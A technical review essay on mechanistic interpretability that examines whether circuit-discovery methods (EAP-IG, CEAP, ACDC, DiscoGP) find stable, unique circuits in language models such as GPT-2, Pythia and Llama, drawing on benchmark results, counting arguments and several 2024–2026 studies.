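Changing the settings had an even larger effect in some cases. For the task of completing a range of years, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When they used a different replacement value and combined scores by the median instead of the sum, they got a circuit of 10 connections. Only three connections appeared in both circuits (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the model's answer on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better.

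Their results for the name task in the same model are less informative. One pair of circuits shared a single connection, but all seven circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. Because these circuits don't perform the task, their low overlap is weak evidence of how consistently the methods find circuits that do.

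Better estimation removes some of the noise. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG averages the gradient equally over the whole path between the two inputs, even if a component's output changes in only one part of it. Suppose a head's output rises from 0 to 8 in the first half of the path and then stays there, and the gradient is 1 in the first half and 1/3 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives the head a score of about 5.3. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient in each part of the path by the change in output in that part, which gives 8 × 1 + 0 × 1/3 = 8.

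Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task. CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent from sample to sample as EAP-IG's, and often more so. CEAP can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found with exact patching, because that variation is in the model.

### Rankings and known circuits

*MIB* compares estimators by how well their circuits reproduce the model at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. In its April 2025 results, EAP-IG did best on average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites that ranking, but EAP-IG did poorly in that paper's own experiments. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy, while ACDC's circuits with the same number of connections reached 88% to 96%. The paper suggests that choosing connections one by one from a ranking can leave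 them disconnected from each other.

These findings are compatible because MIB's comparison did not include ACDC. It also used the logit difference across many sizes, while the copying experiments used accuracy, which gives no partial credit to a circuit that moves toward the right answer without reaching it. But the ranking doesn't show which method to trust for a particular task.

A method that reproduces the model well may still fail to find the right parts. To test this, *MIB* includes a transformer trained to perform the name task with a circuit specified in advance. Here are some of the results, along with the scores for GPT-2 small on the same task. The GPT-2 small score is the circuit-model distance, where zero is best. The score for the known circuit is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one.

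| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small | Finding the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP with outputs from corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with averages | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

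Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random at finding the known circuit in an artificial model. MIB used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and notes that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. Averages and optimal ablation did poorly on GPT-2 small but slightly better than corrupted prompts on the known circuit. One artificial model is weak evidence for preferring any of these methods, but it shows that a circuit's low distance from the model doesn't guarantee that a researcher has credited the right connections.

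Miller and colleagues got a much clearer result from two tiny compiled transformers. An earlier study had tested three search methods on these models, including ACDC, and none had fully recovered the circuits that the study treated as correct. But those circuits included every connection that matters when outputs are replaced with zeros, while the methods had replaced them with outputs from other inputs. After Miller and colleagues corrected the circuits to match and made all three methods work on connections, each method recovered both circuits perfectly. At least in these simple models, the apparent errors came from mismatched definitions.

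### What has been stable

The heads that earlier researchers identified by hand tend to reappear in a learned search that uses a different metric. Khadka trained a program to discard connections in GPT-2 small while keeping the KL divergence low, then applied it to behaviors it hadn't seen in training. For six behaviors with published circuits, the circuits it found included 42 of the 44 components named in the earlier work. The test is lenient because each circuit kept between 480 and 1,175 connections, enough to involve many of the model's 144 heads.

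Repeating a search also helps separate stable parts from accidental ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that 57% to 82% of the connections ACDC selected for every kind of input appeared in all three repetitions of the search, compared with 1% to 2% of the connections selected for only one kind. It recommends keeping the connections that most repetitions select.

Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own EAP-IG circuits score well below that. They also want researchers to justify their settings and report whether the circuit remains stable when those settings change. They acknowledge that an overlap score counts a trivial connection as much as a vital one. A circuit whose main component never changes could therefore fail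 the 0.8 standard because its less important connections vary.

The most useful addition to a claim about a single component is a second measurement in the opposite direction. A careful report on head A would include both results, for instance that A alone recovers 80% of the behavior and that removing A reduces it by 40%, with outputs from the corrupted prompt as replacements and the logit difference as the score. It would also include the spread of both figures across prompts, and whether A still ranks first with averages as replacements and on a new sample of sentences.

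## Whether a behavior has a single circuit

Better measurement would settle only some of these disagreements. The scores for heads A, B and C contain no noise, yet with a pass mark of 5, A alone and B with C are both valid circuits, even though they share no heads. This is non-uniqueness, where different circuits pass the same tests for the same behavior.

With a pass mark of 9, there are again two circuits without a spare head, A with B and A with C, but both contain A. The claim that A is the mechanism can still hold if every such circuit contains A, but not if one of them works without it.

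### All the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests guarantee a single explanation. They treat two explanations of the same behavior, in the same kind of terms, as conflicting if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The networks were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One search tried every subnetwork, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. The other started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate values. A match was perfect only if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always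 changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

In one search, several subnetworks computed XOR without error, and a single subnetwork could match more than one arrangement of logic gates. In the other, two different algorithms each fitted the network perfectly in more than one place.

A loose threshold can't explain this, because the scores were perfect. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model's inputs are far more varied, so the result might not apply there.

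### Two circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (a different paper from the one on OR gates), looked for more than one circuit for the same behavior in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP, a search method that learns which connections to keep. It favors small circuits that give the right answers with everything else set to zero and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits.

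For the name task, the paper reports two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both always favored the right name, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The real circuits shared about twice as many despite the penalty, which suggests that some connections are hard to replace.

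The circuits' components overlapped much more, at 64.2%. But each circuit included around 70% of all components, so chance alone would produce about 54% overlap. Neither circuit helps much in identifying which heads deserve credit, because neither leaves many out.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and together used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Other methods were unstable too. ACDC, for example, gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it considered the heads within a layer.

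They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active during normal operation, unlike a backup that activates only after a failure. Their own removal test makes me doubt this.

Without the first circuit, the model still had all but 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet it picked the right name only 46% of the time. If the circuits were independent, the second should have kept working. Either the shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the model's other connections interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone. The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task in isolation, which is a weaker claim than that they are independent.

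### A circuit with three connections

The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves. Among them, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

This is a strange head to find there, because in the intact model it lowers the right name's logit. A likely explanation is that the circuit cuts off the head's queries and keys, so the head attends to every word equally. It then suppresses both names, but it suppresses John more because John appears twice and Mary once, which leaves Mary with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

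Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. The search succeeded again when they split the prompts by the order of the names.

They take this as evidence that even the three together are essential only when the two orders are treated as one task. But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without detecting which name occurs twice.

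### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting such pairs of circuits. They treat each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the amounts its connections add. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, some circuits must have nearly the same effect.

Suppose a network has 20 connections, each adding between −1 and 1 to a logit difference, and a circuit keeps 10 of them. There are 184,756 such circuits. Their sums lie between −10 and 10, so rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves only 201 possible values, with an average of 919 circuits for each. In general, two circuits must agree to within δ if

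*number of circuits with s connections > (2sB/δ + 1)^D*

where B is the most that one connection can add or subtract, and D is the number of values on which the circuits must agree, counting every relevant logit on every prompt.

If enough circuits share a rounded value, at least two of them must be mostly different from each other. And if the model's logit for its top answer exceeds every other logit by more than twice the largest error in a circuit's logits, the circuit will have the same top answer.

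The counting argument gives a guarantee only when the exponent D, the number of prompts, is small enough. With two prompts, the small example has 40,401 combinations of rounded values, fewer than the number of circuits. With three prompts it has 8.1 million, more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof counts one connection per head and MLP block, which gives 156 for GPT-2 small. With that count, the guarantee holds for only about 20 prompts, even if δ is as large as B. The experiments instead divide the model into about 32,000 connections, which would extend the guarantee to nearly 600 prompts for circuits of 1,000 connections.

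The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem. Two circuits can agree with each other and both be wrong, so the proof has to assume separately that they stay close to the full model. It also assumes that contributions approximately add up, which is reasonable for small changes, but these circuits drop about 97% of the connections. Additivity also fails for the chain in which head S steers head W, because S contributes nothing without W. The argument makes it plausible that a behavior can have more than one circuit, but the evidence for this in real models is mainly experimental.

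### Seventy-five copying circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different do different things. The model's task is to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words, and "A B C" again, it should produce "D". The paper used ACDC to find circuits for words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

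Initial results suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently. Circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were larger. In the largest model, circuits for the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits for the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones.

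The paper tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections found in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition where they were found, which suggests they were not very specialized for the words used to select them. Adding the same number of random connections helped very little.

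Connections found in every condition recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, and they recovered the least in the largest model. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The shared core therefore consists of the connections found in most of the circuits, not just those found in all of them.

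A separate experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, replaced the model's internal state at the final position with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one.

These results are only meaningful if the procedure can detect a real difference, so the paper included a positive control, using ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer broke the copying but not the table lookup, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite.

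The procedure separated the two mechanisms in all six models. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

A smaller experiment on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects also found different circuits that were largely interchangeable. Neither experiment rules out finer specialization, because the circuits don't distinguish between positions in the prompt. The paper attributes the variation to an unstable search and to the model having several adequate circuits. It leaves open whether the model also contains separate pathways that each produce the behavior on their own.

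### Recurrence and the clean component

If researchers can find many circuits for a behavior, there is more reason to credit a component that appears in all of them than one that appears in only a few. In the copying study, many components changed from search to search, but the shared core contained a disproportionate number of heads with clear roles, namely previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. In Pythia-1b, the core included every head that the paper labeled as an induction head. Heads that mostly attend to the start of the text were underrepresented.

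With a pass mark of 9, A has this stronger claim because it appears in every valid circuit. B and C can replace each other, but nothing can replace A. A component appears in every valid circuit exactly when it is necessary, provided that adding components never makes a circuit fail. If the model passed without A, the rest of the model would be a valid circuit that doesn't contain A.

This standard has the same weakness as removing components one at a time. Head P writes the whole answer in normal use, but its backup Q can score 9 alone, so P is in every valid circuit only if the pass mark is above 9.

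A part's presence in every circuit that a search *finds* is weaker evidence, because the search may keep finding the same parts simply because they are easy to find. The three-connection circuit for the name task was built from connections that appeared in all 20 searches, yet removing any one of them from the full model barely affected accuracy.

### Consistency and specificity

A component may also recur because the model uses it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* distinguishes consistency (whether the same components matter across examples of a task) from specificity (whether they matter more to that task than to others). It covers six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, and finds a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each circuit is again the top 10% of components.

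The paper measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. To measure specificity, it removed those common parts and compared the damage with the average damage from removing other tasks' common parts. With EAP-IG as the estimator, the results were nearly opposite for large and small components:

| Unit | Median reuse across examples | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
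|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Relevance patching gave a similar contrast. Someone studying heads and MLP blocks would find a compact, stable circuit for addition, but removing it would damage the other tasks about as much as addition. If they studied neurons instead, they would find parts that matter much more to the task at hand, but most of the circuit would change from one example to the next. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether a behavior looks concentrated or spread out.

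Although only 3.9% of an example's circuit is reused, that is still around 900 neurons or more, because each circuit contains a tenth of the model's neurons, or at least 22,900. Removing a task's recurring neurons caused the large, task-specific damage shown in the table, except on the name task, where accuracy did not change.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. These components may do general work that many behaviors need. The paper suggests that reusing them could help models generalize, in which case the overlap is a property of the model rather than the result of failing to isolate the right circuit.

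If removing a component destroys addition and everything else, the component is necessary for addition, but calling it the addition mechanism would be misleading. Addition did have some components of its own. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in the circuit of the task being compared eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

### Spread within a prompt or across prompts

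Averaging over prompts can also make a behavior look more spread out than it is on any single prompt. Suppose ten heads each add an average of 1 point to the behavior's score. They may all add 1 point on every prompt, or each may add all 10 points on a different tenth of the prompts. Removing one head lowers the score slightly on every prompt in the first case, but destroys the behavior on a tenth of the prompts in the second.

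*Summing Up the Facts* finds that factual recall uses several distinct mechanisms within a single prompt. Their contributions add up to the right answer, though none is sufficient alone.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an "additive motif", in which several mechanisms each partly favor the right answer and their sum selects it. Suppose a model has to name the country where the Colosseum is. One mechanism adds 2 points to everything associated with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Another adds 2 points to every country, including Italy and Spain. Each mechanism alone leaves a tie, but together they give Italy 4 points and the others 2, so even for this one prompt, the answer can't be credited to a single mechanism.

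There are signs that different prompts in the name task use different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For a head that attends to a particular word, the method splits the attention score into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most important contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that supplied the removed contributions.

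The circuits formed clear groups, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads also received different signals in different groups, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. A name mover can therefore have the same clear function on every prompt while other components influence it in different ways. In a test with four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

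They don't test whether a circuit from one group also works on prompts from another. That test matters because the circuits in the copying study looked different too. Differences in the signals are better evidence of separate mechanisms than differences in the list of connections, but they don't replace the test.

A model's choice of pronoun is harder to classify. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and asked for the technician's pronoun. A model would answer "they" if it tracks which pronoun belongs to the technician, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows a gender stereotype.

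For each of these three mechanisms, the researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that carried the relevant information. They then swapped the stream's components along those directions between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as that mechanism would cause it to. They found all three in every model they searched this way, and none dominated throughout. The directions for remembering and stereotyping behaved so similarly that they may not be fully separate, while those for recency were distinct.

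No single mechanism explained the models' answers, but a weighted combination of mechanisms accounted for 91% to 99.5% of them. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms are all active at once and compete, which would mean that the behavior is spread across several mechanisms within a single prompt. The good fit alone doesn't establish this, because a combination could also fit a model that relied on different mechanisms for different prompts. The swaps show that each mechanism can change an answer, but they don't measure how much each contributes without intervention.

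### Weak tests or interchangeable parts

One possible explanation for non-uniqueness is that the tests are too permissive. Chen and colleagues accept a circuit for the name task if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, so its other behavior can vary widely. The three-connection circuit seems to pass because of this leeway.

Their results with another search method, Edge Pruning, also support this view. When circuits only had to get the answer right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues instead argue that the stricter requirement forces circuits to keep connections unrelated to the task, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

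A test could instead stay within the task and check whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 prompts for the name task, and the model picks the wrong name on only 640 of them. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of the prompts without reproducing any of its errors. Checking the errors separately could rule out circuits that reach the right answers in a different way from the model.

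Stricter tests can't always narrow the candidates to a single circuit, though, because some networks have interchangeable parts. For the majority vote among nine identical components, the accurate explanation is that any five of them are enough. Requiring a circuit to reproduce every internal value of the model would rule out everything but the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, since it can be useful if it predicts what a model will do or lets someone control it. One of several valid circuits may be enough to predict a behavior, but removing the behavior is harder because every valid circuit has to fail.
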